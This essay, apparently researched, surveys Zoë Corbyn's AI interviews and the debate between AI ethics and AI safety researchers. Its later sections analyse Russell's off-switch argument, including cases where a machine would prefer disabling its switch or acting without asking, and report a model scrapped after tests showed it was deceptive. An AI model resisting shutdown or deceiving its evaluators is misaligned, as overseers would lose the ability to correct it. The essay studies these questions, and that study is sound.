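# Zoë Corbyn's AI interviews and the debate over existential risk and present-day harms

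## Which AI interviews Corbyn published, and the debate they entered

Zoë Corbyn is a freelance journalist from Perth, Western Australia, who covers science, technology and higher education. Much of her work appears in the Guardian and the Observer, British newspapers that shared an owner and website until 2025. According to Live Forever Club's profile *Zoe Corbyn*, last updated in May 2022, she took degrees in chemistry and science communication, reported for Research Fortnight, Research Europe and Times Higher Education, and moved from London to San Francisco in May 2010 to freelance.

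Between 2021 and 2024 Corbyn, who also writes about other subjects, published a handful of pieces about people who study AI. They came out during a public quarrel over which of AI's dangers deserve attention. Some researchers think our biggest worry should be that AI might end human civilisation. Others think the damage it already does should come first, and some of them think the talk of extinction is part of the problem.

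### The two communities

The debate is roughly between two groups of researchers with confusingly similar names. The AI safety community is mainly concerned with keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. Its central fear is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Its members argue roughly that because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, nobody can simply look up what goals a system has ended up with. On this view, if a system far more capable than people had a goal they did not intend, it would have a reason to resist correction, since correction would keep it from achieving that goal. If it resisted successfully, people might never get another chance to correct it.

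AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and power in AI systems now in use. Its members study present-day harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Much of their work concerns algorithmic bias, systematic errors or outcomes of a computer system that disadvantage particular groups. For example, a company might train hiring software on records of the people it hired in the past. If its managers favoured men, the software can learn that preference and apply it to every new applicant, and the women it rejects may never find out why.

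Ethics and safety researchers work with different kinds of evidence, which explains some of the friction between them. Ethics researchers can often test products that companies have already sold. Safety researchers can test today's systems too, but they have to argue from those to more powerful systems that don't exist yet. This can look like speculation to ethics researchers. Safety researchers answer that their work needs to be done before those systems are built.

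Under these definitions, a person can worry about both biased hiring software and losing control of a superhuman machine, and many people do. The two concerns conflict only if one also accepts the distraction claim, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present-day harms. This claim is easily confused with two other views, that existential risk is negligible and that it is real but less urgent. The distraction claim could be true even if the risk were large, and someone could think the risk is close to zero without believing that discussing it distracts from anything. Critics of the extinction debate hold different combinations of these views, so it helps to check which ones each critic has asserted.

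### The pieces

Corbyn's known AI pieces are three interviews and a feature.

| Date | Subject | Form | Subject's new book |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Kate Crawford | Interview | *Atlas of AI* |
| 26 March 2023 | Meredith Broussard | Interview | *More Than a Glitch* |
| Probably November 2023 | Fei-Fei Li | Interview | *The Worlds I See* |
| Early 2024 | Hilke Schellmann's investigation of hiring software | Feature | *The Algorithm* |

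Crawford studies the social and political side of AI, including the labour and natural resources that go into it. According to her website, she is a research professor at the University of Southern California and holds a senior post at Microsoft Research, so she criticises the industry partly from inside it. Broussard is a data journalist at New York University who works on bias in AI. She coined "technochauvinism" for the blind belief that technical solutions are superior.

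Li differs from the others because she helped to build the field they criticise. She is a computer scientist at Stanford University whose early work underlies today's generative AI. Schellmann is an investigative journalist who became interested in hiring software in 2017, when a Lyft driver mentioned being interviewed by a "robot" (Knight Science Journalism, 2024).

Corbyn's authorship is best documented for the Broussard interview. The catalogue of the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists *AI expert Meredith Broussard* (Corbyn, 2023) with her byline. The entry is dated 6 April 2023, but the Guardian web address in it contains 26 March, which is the better guide to the publication date.

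The evidence for the other three is weaker. The technology site Fudzilla's *Microsoft claims AI is neither artificial or intelligent* (8 June 2021) confirms that Crawford had just spoken to the Guardian but does not identify the interviewer. For Li, there is a listing from the Stanford institute she co-directs, Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, which has a headline and a one-line summary but no byline, outlet or date. The month is inferred from her memoir, which came out in November 2023 according to McKinsey's *Dr. Fei-Fei Li sees ‘worlds’ of possibilities in a multidisciplinary approach*. Schellmann's book appeared in January 2024, which is consistent with a feature early that year but does not show who wrote it.

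Corbyn may well have also conducted The Observer's June 2024 interview with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist at Google who expects people to merge with their machines and looks forward to it. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* repeats the interview's most striking line. The table omits the interview because no record with a byline has turned up. No later AI piece under Corbyn's name has turned up either. Catalogues include only part of what a freelancer publishes, so the list could easily be incomplete.

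Everyone in the table had a new book out, as its last column shows, and so did Kurzweil. Publishers offer their authors for interview when a book appears, and newspapers accept. The *Media* page on Broussard's website lists more than two dozen interviews, including the Guardian's. The order of names therefore mostly reflects publishers' calendars rather than changes in Corbyn's views on AI risk. Timing interviews to new books also favours scholars and journalists who write for general readers over engineers whose arguments exist only in technical papers.

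### Two interviews that belong to other journalists

The table doesn't include Timnit Gebru or Stuart Russell, though a reader who knows the debate might expect both. Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google, is among the best-known critics of the industry from the ethics side. Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is among the best-known academics warning about loss of control. Other journalists have interviewed both for the Guardian. Harris (2023), in *‘There was all sorts of toxic behaviour’*, spoke to Gebru about her sacking and about discrimination in AI. Ian Sample, who presents the paper's science podcast, talked to Russell about his book *Human Compatible* in the Guardian's *Stuart Russell on why now is the time to start thinking about superintelligent AI* (2019), the episode of 18 October.

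There is no known interview by Corbyn with Gebru or Russell. One may exist, but without it there is no basis for presenting their published views as answers to Corbyn.

### Where the pieces fall in the debate

The argument about extinction was old, but it became front-page news in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and three events then shaped the debate that year.

An open letter dated 22 March 2023 called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, organised the letter. The signatories were worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as the possibility of losing control of civilisation.

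The second event was a narrower, one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, which made the statement hard to ignore but also made people already suspicious of those companies sceptical of it.

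On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Delegates from 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced systems. The summit brought existential risk into diplomacy within eight months of an open letter on the subject.

Corbyn's pieces mostly cannot be read as replies to these events. The Crawford interview came out nearly two years before the letter, when few newspaper readers had any reason to think about extinction by AI. The Broussard interview appeared four days after the date on the letter, but most press coverage of the letter began only around 29 March, and an interview tied to a new book would have been in preparation for longer than four days.

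Concern about present-day harms predates the extinction warnings of 2023, so it did not arise as a response to them. Broussard's earlier book on the limits of technology, *Artificial Unintelligence*, dates from 2018, and Crawford was making her case in 2021. Warnings about advanced AI were also circulating before 2023. Russell warned about machines that outsmart people on a Guardian podcast in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In 2023, both arguments became part of the same news cycle.

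Only Li's interview can reasonably be counted as part of the 2023 debate. If the November date is right, it appeared in the month of the Bletchley summit. The debate certainly came up during her publicity tour. The Economist promoted its 22 November podcast episode, *Fei-Fei Li on how to really think about the future of AI* (2023), by saying that existential fears had dominated the global conversation since ChatGPT's launch. This promotional copy is weak evidence of what the world's press had been printing, but it shows what the Economist's editors took for granted.

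### What a headline can show

This account relies on catalogue records, reports in other outlets and what the interviewees have said and written elsewhere. It does not draw on the full text of Corbyn's interviews, so it does not characterise her individual questions. The interviews' headlines are public, and they are useful if one is careful about what they can show.

Editors usually write headlines, and reporters often have little say in them. The headlines on the Broussard and Li interviews follow a common newspaper pattern of a name, a colon, and a line in quotation marks. Readers can reasonably infer from such a headline that the interviewee said something very close to those words, and that someone at the newspaper thought they would draw readers in. The headline is a small example of framing, or choosing which aspects of an issue a news story makes prominent. Readers cannot infer what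 question prompted the line or how long the interview spent on the topic, let alone what the interviewer thinks.

Headlines also change as other outlets copy them. Crawford told the Guardian that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, because it is made from natural resources and people do the work that makes it look autonomous. Fudzilla's headline attributes this claim to Microsoft. The article's first sentence corrects the error, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought that one of the largest companies in AI had disowned the term.

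Li's headline reflects her views much more accurately. It describes her as "more concerned about the risks that are here and now", and the summary line at Stanford HAI adds that existential worries are not her priority. She discussed the subject at greater length on Science Friday, an American radio programme. The presenter, Ira Flatow, asked her to confirm that she did not believe AI posed an existential threat. Li did not say yes, but said that she respected the discussion as a scholar and that as of now she saw the more urgent risks in the social domain, naming disinformation, changes to jobs, bias and invasions of privacy.

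So the headline has her ranking right, but it omits her respect for the other side and the phrase "as of now", which leaves room for the ranking to change. A hurried reader could easily mistake the headline for a denial that the risk exists, or for the distraction claim, though neither the headline nor her answer to Flatow makes either claim.

Li's headline also differs from the earlier ones because it depends on readers knowing about existential risk. Broussard's, "Racism, sexism and ableism are systemic problems", would make sense to someone who had never heard of it, and so would Crawford's remark that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. Li's uses the comparison "more concerned" without stating what she is less concerned about. Whether Corbyn or Li brought the subject up, an editor was by then confident that readers could fill that in.

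## The case for putting present-day harms first

Crawford, Broussard, Schellmann and Gebru all want people to pay more attention to what AI already does, but they object to different things. Crawford objects to what the industry consumes and whom it underpays. Broussard objects to the belief that software is fairer than people. Schellmann doubts that some of the products employers buy work, and Gebru thinks the big companies are building the wrong kind of system. Most of these objections do not directly concern existential risk, so the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present-day harms needs a separate argument.

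### Crawford on what AI is made of

The work behind *Atlas of AI* began in 2016, when Crawford and her collaborator Vladan Joler tried to draw everything needed to make an Amazon Echo voice-controlled speaker work. They spent two years tracing its supply chains, including where the chips came from, where the metal was smelted and where the speakers ended up as waste. The book, which applies the same method to the whole industry, took Crawford five years to write. In one chapter she drives from Silicon Valley to a small mining community in Nevada to see where lithium comes from.

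She says AI is not artificial because it depends on three main supply chains, which she described to the magazine Renewable Matter. Low-paid miners dig up the lithium and cobalt used in the hardware. Companies take data from the public internet or buy it from brokers. Low-paid workers label the data, rate the systems' answers and sometimes pose as chatbots.

She has a separate reason for saying that AI isn't intelligent either. She told MIT Technology Review that the field's original sin was to assume that computers are like human brains and will grow up if people train them like children. In her view, the systems actually do statistical analysis at scale, with all the problems of the data that goes into it.

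The first half of the slogan is much better supported than the second. Nobody can seriously dispute the mines or the data centres, though some of the numbers are loose. Crawford cites an estimate that data centres use 1 to 1.3% of the world's electricity, but this includes data centres that have nothing to do with AI. The second half draws a conclusion about what the systems are from a description of how they work. Even if "statistics at scale" is a fair description, it doesn't show how capable the systems could become.

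Crawford also criticises the standard AI textbook by Peter Norvig and Russell, who is on the other side of the debate. She says it presents AI systems as intelligent agents that choose the best possible action. She thinks this encourages people to see AI as purely technical, and so as objective and neutral.

It is fair to complain that a definition of an agent leaves out the miner and the person labelling images. But "best" in such a definition means best according to some objective, which somebody has to choose. A program that picks the most profitable tenants for a landlord could satisfy the definition perfectly without being neutral. Russell worries about machines that pursue the wrong objective very well, so he can hardly think that a good decision-maker is automatically harmless.

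### Broussard on why better data is not enough

Broussard criticizes technochauvinism, which includes the belief that technology is neutral. Engineers who hold this belief tend to treat each biased result as a glitch they can fix with more representative data. She thinks this approach often misses the problem, as her kidney example shows.

Doctors measure kidney health with a number called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A lower number means a sicker patient, and in the United States a patient can join the transplant waiting list once it falls to about 20. Until around 2021, the usual calculation raised the result if the patient was Black. Broussard told The Markup in *Confronting the Biases Embedded in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that this adjustment rested on a false assumption that Black people have greater muscle mass.

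Suppose the multiplier is 1.2, and two patients have identical blood tests that give an unadjusted score of 18. The white patient's score stays at 18, so she qualifies, but the Black patient's rises to 21.6, so she has to wait. She will qualify only when her unadjusted score has dropped below 17, and by then her kidneys will be in worse shape than the white patient's were when she qualified.

If a company trained an AI system on millions of these records to predict who needs a transplant, the system would learn the old rule very accurately. Collecting more records of Black patients wouldn't help, because every recorded score would already contain the multiplier. A campaign by doctors and patients got the formula changed.

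The example supports Broussard's claim that better data *alone* cannot remove bias. But the remedy was a better formula, so the example doesn't show that technical fixes are useless. Broussard wants some uses of technology to end even if it can be made more accurate. In a talk at Cambridge, *Meredith Broussard, Confronting Race, Gender and Ability Bias in Tech* (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2023), she accepted that more varied training photographs would improve face recognition. But police use it disproportionately against communities they already watch too closely, so she wants them to stop using it. A more accurate system might make that problem worse.

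In the same talk, Broussard described an algorithm that the city of Rotterdam had used to flag possible welfare fraud. It treated poor Dutch language skills as a warning sign, which put recent immigrants under suspicion. Reporters from Wired and Lighthouse Reports obtained the code, data, model and documentation, and she said no outsider had previously had access to all four.

### Schellmann on testing software from the outside

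Companies that sell hiring software rarely allow that kind of access, so Schellmann tests their products as an applicant would. Her book also covers software that monitors employees.

In 2021 Schellmann and another journalist, Sheridan Wall, set up a fake job opening on MyInterview, a service that scores candidates on recorded interviews. She answered the questions by reading aloud in German from a Wikipedia article about psychometrics. The software transcribed this as nonsensical English and rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist working with the company explained that the algorithm had used her intonation.

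If even one candidate can earn a good score by reading out an encyclopaedia in the wrong language, a good score doesn't show that a candidate gave sensible answers. The explanation about intonation hardly helps, because an employer would still need evidence that intonation predicts how well somebody does the job.

But a single test cannot show how often the software goes wrong, or whether it does worse than a tired manager with a pile of CVs. It also cannot show discrimination, because a tester would need to try the software on many people from known groups and count the errors for each group.

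### "Gender Shades" and what followed

Gebru helped run a test of this kind. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women. A dermatologist determined the skin type of each face on a six-point scale. They put the three lightest types in one group and the three darkest in another, then compared the error rates.

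| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company might have advertised the figures in the first column, but they don't show that two of the products got about one in three darker-skinned women wrong, on a task where tossing a coin would get one in two wrong.

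The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African portraits separately, since these were consistent in quality and included people of many skin types, and found nearly the same pattern. In that group, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else.

The cause is less clear. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that skin colour might not fully explain the errors, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis by Muthukumar, which concluded that skin type itself has a minimal effect. The cause matters to anyone trying to repair the software, but it makes little difference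 to the women the software misclassifies.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the products and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. This suggests that public embarrassment contributed to the improvement.

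The improvement may have been smaller than it looks, though. The retest used the same portraits, and *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) raises the possibility that companies had by then trained on them. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that, with few exceptions, products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai still did worst on darker-skinned and female faces across several tasks. Microsoft eventually gave up on gender classification, announcing in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that from June 2022 new customers could no longer use its face service to infer gender.

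"Gender Shades" tested software that guesses a person's gender, though people often cite it as a study of face recognition, as Broussard did in her Cambridge talk. Face recognition identifies who someone is, and its mistakes can get an innocent person arrested. The US standards agency NIST later tested face recognition and found that false positive rates differed by orders of magnitude between demographic groups, according to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026).

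A British case from December 2025 shows that the problem persists. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software that UK police use to search for faces in their national database. At one of the lower settings, the software wrongly produced a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate for Black people was more than a hundred times the rate for white people.

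The software was an old version, and its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, but police were still using the old one. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data regulator, complained in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told her office about the problem.

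### "Stochastic Parrots" and the reply to the pause letter

In Gebru's other famous paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, which learn to predict text, were getting too big. In about two years, the largest had grown from 340 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The "parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability without understanding what they mean.

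"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" bases part of its argument on the environmental harm of training language models. It cites an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That figure includes an unusually energy-intensive automated search for a good model design. Training one ordinary model of the time took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper also argues that the harm is unfairly distributed, which doesn't depend on the larger figure. People in the Maldives may lose their country to rising seas, while nobody builds comparable models in their language, Dhivehi.

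They also argue that a huge dataset is not necessarily diverse. Young people and people in rich countries write a disproportionate share of online text, and collection and filtering narrow the range of voices further. When a dataset is too large to document, its makers can't say what the model has learned from it. Readers add to the problem because they tend to find meaning in fluent text whether or not anyone intended it. Bender and colleagues recommended weighing the environmental impact and financial cost before starting, and collecting no more data than developers can document.

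Two years later, the organisers of the March 2023 pause letter cited this paper to support their warning, which displeased its authors. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

On 31 March, DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, published the formal reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Its summary says that the harms of AI come from "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It lists the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the statement agrees with some of the letter's proposals but says that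 fearmongering and hype overshadow them. It urges regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and working conditions, and calls it dangerous for people to distract themselves with fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse.

The insults in the reply make it easy to miss a point about responsibility. When people talk about what "powerful digital minds" might do, they leave out the company that built the system, and the reply's authors wanted that company included.

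Gebru has since spent more of her time on what she would build instead. She told Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, that "we are living in someone else's imagination", meaning that a few rich people decide what technology is for and everyone else can only react. She proposes a federation of small organisations, each making tools for a few languages that its members know well.

She gave an engineering reason for this in *Frugal AI*, an AI Now Institute interview published before India's February 2026 AI summit. A speech recogniser has a defined task, turning speech into text. She said OpenAI's Whisper, a more general model, had turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into one about a man with a "terror knife" who killed people. In her view, a system that accepts any input and can produce any output is "never going to be safe", because nobody has defined what it should do.

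By the summer, Gebru was describing her field as "corporate-driven and sloppy" in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* and complaining that researchers test models on the data used to train them. She is critical of the AI safety community and traces its ideas partly to eugenics. But many safety researchers would agree that "nobody can specify what this system should do, so nobody can make it safe."

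### From real harms to the distraction claim

The misclassified women and the kidney patients would matter just as much if superhuman AI were certain to arrive next year. So showing that present-day harms are real isn't enough to establish how much attention existential risk should get. Critics who call existential risk a distraction need a further premise, and they don't all use the same one.

Some people argue that attention is limited, so present-day harms should come first. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Regulators do have limited staff, and a legislature can debate only so many bills in a session.

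But if the supply of attention is fixed, every hour an inspector spends on hiring software is also an hour not spent on preventing catastrophe. Scarcity means that someone has to choose, but it doesn't determine which choice is right. The supply also may not be fixed. Frightening headlines about extinction might bring in politicians who had never thought about AI before, some of whom would then take an interest in hiring software. Researchers have run experiments on this question.

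Some critics of the industry reject the premise that present-day harms should come first. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, cited a working group on AI policy whose members agreed that both present-day harms and uncertain future risks need urgent attention.

Others say the risk is imaginary. Alex Hanna, a colleague of Gebru's, and Emily Bender, the linguist who led the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Gebru, argue this in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They accuse corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific" reports to steer regulators towards made-up scenarios. They were still making this argument in May 2026, when they devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel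 on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. Broussard told her Cambridge audience that there was no existential risk "that we need to be worried about right now".

If they are right that the danger doesn't exist, time spent on it is wasted. But their arguments for this are weak. Broussard says that AI is "just math", but so is the software in her mortgage and welfare examples, which she argues hurts people. Hanna and Bender say that language models cannot understand or reason. That was already contested when they wrote it in early 2024, and it has become much harder to defend as the models have taken on difficult technical work. Even if it were true, it wouldn't rule out the danger, because a system can do damage without understanding anything.

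Putting present-day harms first also requires the probability of extinction to be very low, since even a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone alive means about eight million deaths on average. Critics can reasonably reply that nobody knows how to estimate this probability, and that such arithmetic lets anyone claim priority by describing a sufficiently awful outcome. These are good reasons to distrust precise figures, but they are not evidence that the true probability is close to zero.

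Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute with Crawford, appeals to justice instead. In remarks quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and many others. She argues that waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else didn't count until then. Her argument doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely, and it works well against anyone who proposes to wait. It has much less force against someone who wants to deal with biased software now and also prevent a catastrophe, which would kill the people Whittaker is worried about along with everybody else.

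Another argument concerns motive. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called the extinction warnings "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful, and it may prefer rules about future machines to rules about the ones it sells today. This is a good reason not to take a chief executive's word for the danger, but people with nothing to sell give the same warning, and their arguments have to be answered on their merits.

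## The case for existential risk, and two replies to it

Stuart Russell is one of the people who give that warning without a product to sell. He has studied AI for more than 40 years, and in 2016 he founded an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, California. He makes the argument in steps, so critics can say which step they reject.

### Russell's argument

Engineers have mostly built AI using what Russell calls the standard model, in which a person states an objective, such as winning a game of chess or reaching the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an interview he gave that October, Russell said this worked well in laboratories. A robot there could do little more than drive to the lift or greet a visitor, and people could foresee most of what might go wrong.

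People are bad at stating objectives. Russell's example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, then saw his food, drink and family turn to gold too. His wish was clear, but it left out exceptions he would never have thought to mention.

A more capable machine makes this worse, because it finds more ways to achieve what somebody carelessly asked for. It also has a reason to stay switched on, even without a survival instinct, because it can't do its task while it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses this line against the view that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone had programmed it to preserve itself.

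The argument explains why a machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, but not how it would be able to. A program that can't prevent its own shutdown is no threat, even if its owner phrased the request badly. The size of the risk therefore depends on how capable the systems become and how much access people give them, and the argument includes no estimate of either.

A chatbot's goals come out of its training, and nobody types them in. A critic could also raise this as an objection, but it hardly helps, because developers may not know what those goals are, whereas Midas knew what he had wished for.

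### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He thinks a machine should aim to do people good while being unsure what that involves, and should treat their behavior as evidence of what it involves. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, an article in Skeptic magazine, the idea came to him on the Paris Metro in 2014, as he listened to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the way to a choir rehearsal.

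He now regrets using the word "alignment" for this problem. People took it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he calls unattainable.

"The Off-Switch Game" shows how uncertainty could help. In the game, a machine can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the user to allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine is deciding whether to move its user's flight a day earlier. It estimates a 50% chance that she would love the extra day, which makes the change worth +10 to her, and a 50% chance that she would miss her sister's wedding, which makes it worth -12.

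| Machine's choice | If the change is good | If the change is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | -12 | -1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the user decide | +10 | 0 | +5 |

Waiting is the best choice because the user knows about the wedding. Half the time she lets the machine go ahead, and half the time she stops it with no loss. The machine doesn't need a separate rule about obedience, since leaving the switch alone best serves its objective.

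Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for any set of values, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the user chooses rationally, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The gain disappears if the machine is already certain, because it learns nothing from the user's decision. Waiting also has no advantage if the machine treats being switched off as a random event unrelated to whether the action was good.

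### Where the example fails

The 5 in the table assumes that the user knows which possibility is true and always decides correctly. Suppose instead that she decides correctly with probability *p*, whichever possibility is true. Waiting is then worth 11*p* - 6, which is better than switching off only if she is right more than about 55% of the time. If she is right less often than that, the machine switches itself off, so it is no use to her as a travel agent, but she still gets to the wedding.

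If the stakes are swapped, so that the change is worth +12 or -10, acting is worth +1 on average. The user must still be right more than about 55% of the time for waiting to be the better choice, but below that point the machine moves the flight without asking.

A confident machine is much harder to restrain. If it is 99% sure that the original change is worth +10, acting is worth 9.78 on average, and it will wait only for a user who is right more than about 98.8% of the time. Sometimes we want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The toddler should not be able to switch the car off. But a machine that is wrongly confident would not let an adult switch it off either.

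A machine that was very unsure about everything would be of little use. In their simulations, making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their conclusion as the need for a fine balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that with an imperfectly rational user, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. It warns designers who use learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

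The user also has to be the only source of the information. If the machine could learn about the wedding from her email, it might do better to disable the switch, read the email and decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised this problem themselves, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists this requirement among the conditions for deference.

Another assumption is that the user knows everything the machine knows. Russell helped to write the paper that drops it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a user who wants a machine to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the machine doesn't. The machine knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one, and she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely, with these values if the code runs:

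| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5, the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | -1, nothing happens | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth -1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of +1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to +1.75. So even though she and the machine are perfectly rational and have the same goal, the best plan has the machine run the code without asking her half the time.

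In this example, the machine could solve the problem by telling the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But they also found cases in which giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, made the machine defer less. This is a problem for the remedy, because the machines that worry Russell most would know far more than they could explain to anyone.

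All of these models also assume a machine whose aim is the user's good. For a system that acquires its aims in training, giving it that aim is most of the problem. The off-switch results describe a kind of machine worth building and give a reason to think that a machine's confidence is dangerous, but they don't show how to turn today's AI systems into that kind of machine.

### Harm that Russell thinks has already happened

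In *Human Compatible*, Russell also applies the argument to a present-day technology, the algorithms that select what people see on social media. A company sets such an algorithm to maximise clicks. The algorithm can get more clicks by showing people things they like. It can also do so by changing the people themselves, because somebody who clicks on the same sort of outrage nine times in ten yields more clicks than somebody with broad tastes who clicks half the time. Russell thinks the algorithms have learned to push users towards more predictable, and often more extreme, views. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and without the algorithm having any representation of political opinions.

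The argument shows why an algorithm with that objective could manipulate its users. Experiments are needed to tell how much feeds have changed anyone's politics, and the example is weaker evidence than Russell's confident telling suggests. But it illustrates his view that a badly chosen objective is already doing damage through fairly stupid software, and that cleverer software would do more.

Russell has kept adding present-day examples. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports his complaint that companies train chatbots to please people, so the chatbots may give answers that are welcome but false. He also said, as Broussard might have, that AI developers had long paid too little attention to ethics, and that this has to change now that algorithms have a role in courts and critical infrastructure.

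### What he wants governments to do

*The Professor's Paradox* (2025), an anonymous online profile, names Russell among more than 1,000 people who signed an October 2025 open letter calling for strict controls on superintelligent AI. In January, he said in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, should wait until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He said companies should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people.

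Russell's tone became sharper in February at a summit in New Delhi, where he told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". As Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, Russell believes that the head of each leading company would like to disarm but can't do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its boss. The incentive he describes doesn't depend on what chief executives privately want, which outsiders can't check, and it explains why he appeals to governments instead of to executives' consciences.

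By October OpenAI had scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same interview he criticised a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He wants mandatory state certification before any model goes on sale, as with passenger aircraft.

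Russell himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison. He had told Handelsblatt in January that "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI. Without a written standard, an inspector can't certify a model. One could reply that a company shouldn't sell a product if it can't say what "safe" means for it, and Russell's demand for proof puts the burden on the company.

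In November 2026, Russell warned of a different danger. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, which lets anyone download them and remove the safeguards. He thinks that within a year such models could pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people, because they could help someone make a biological weapon. He suggests building into computer chips a lock that users can't remove.

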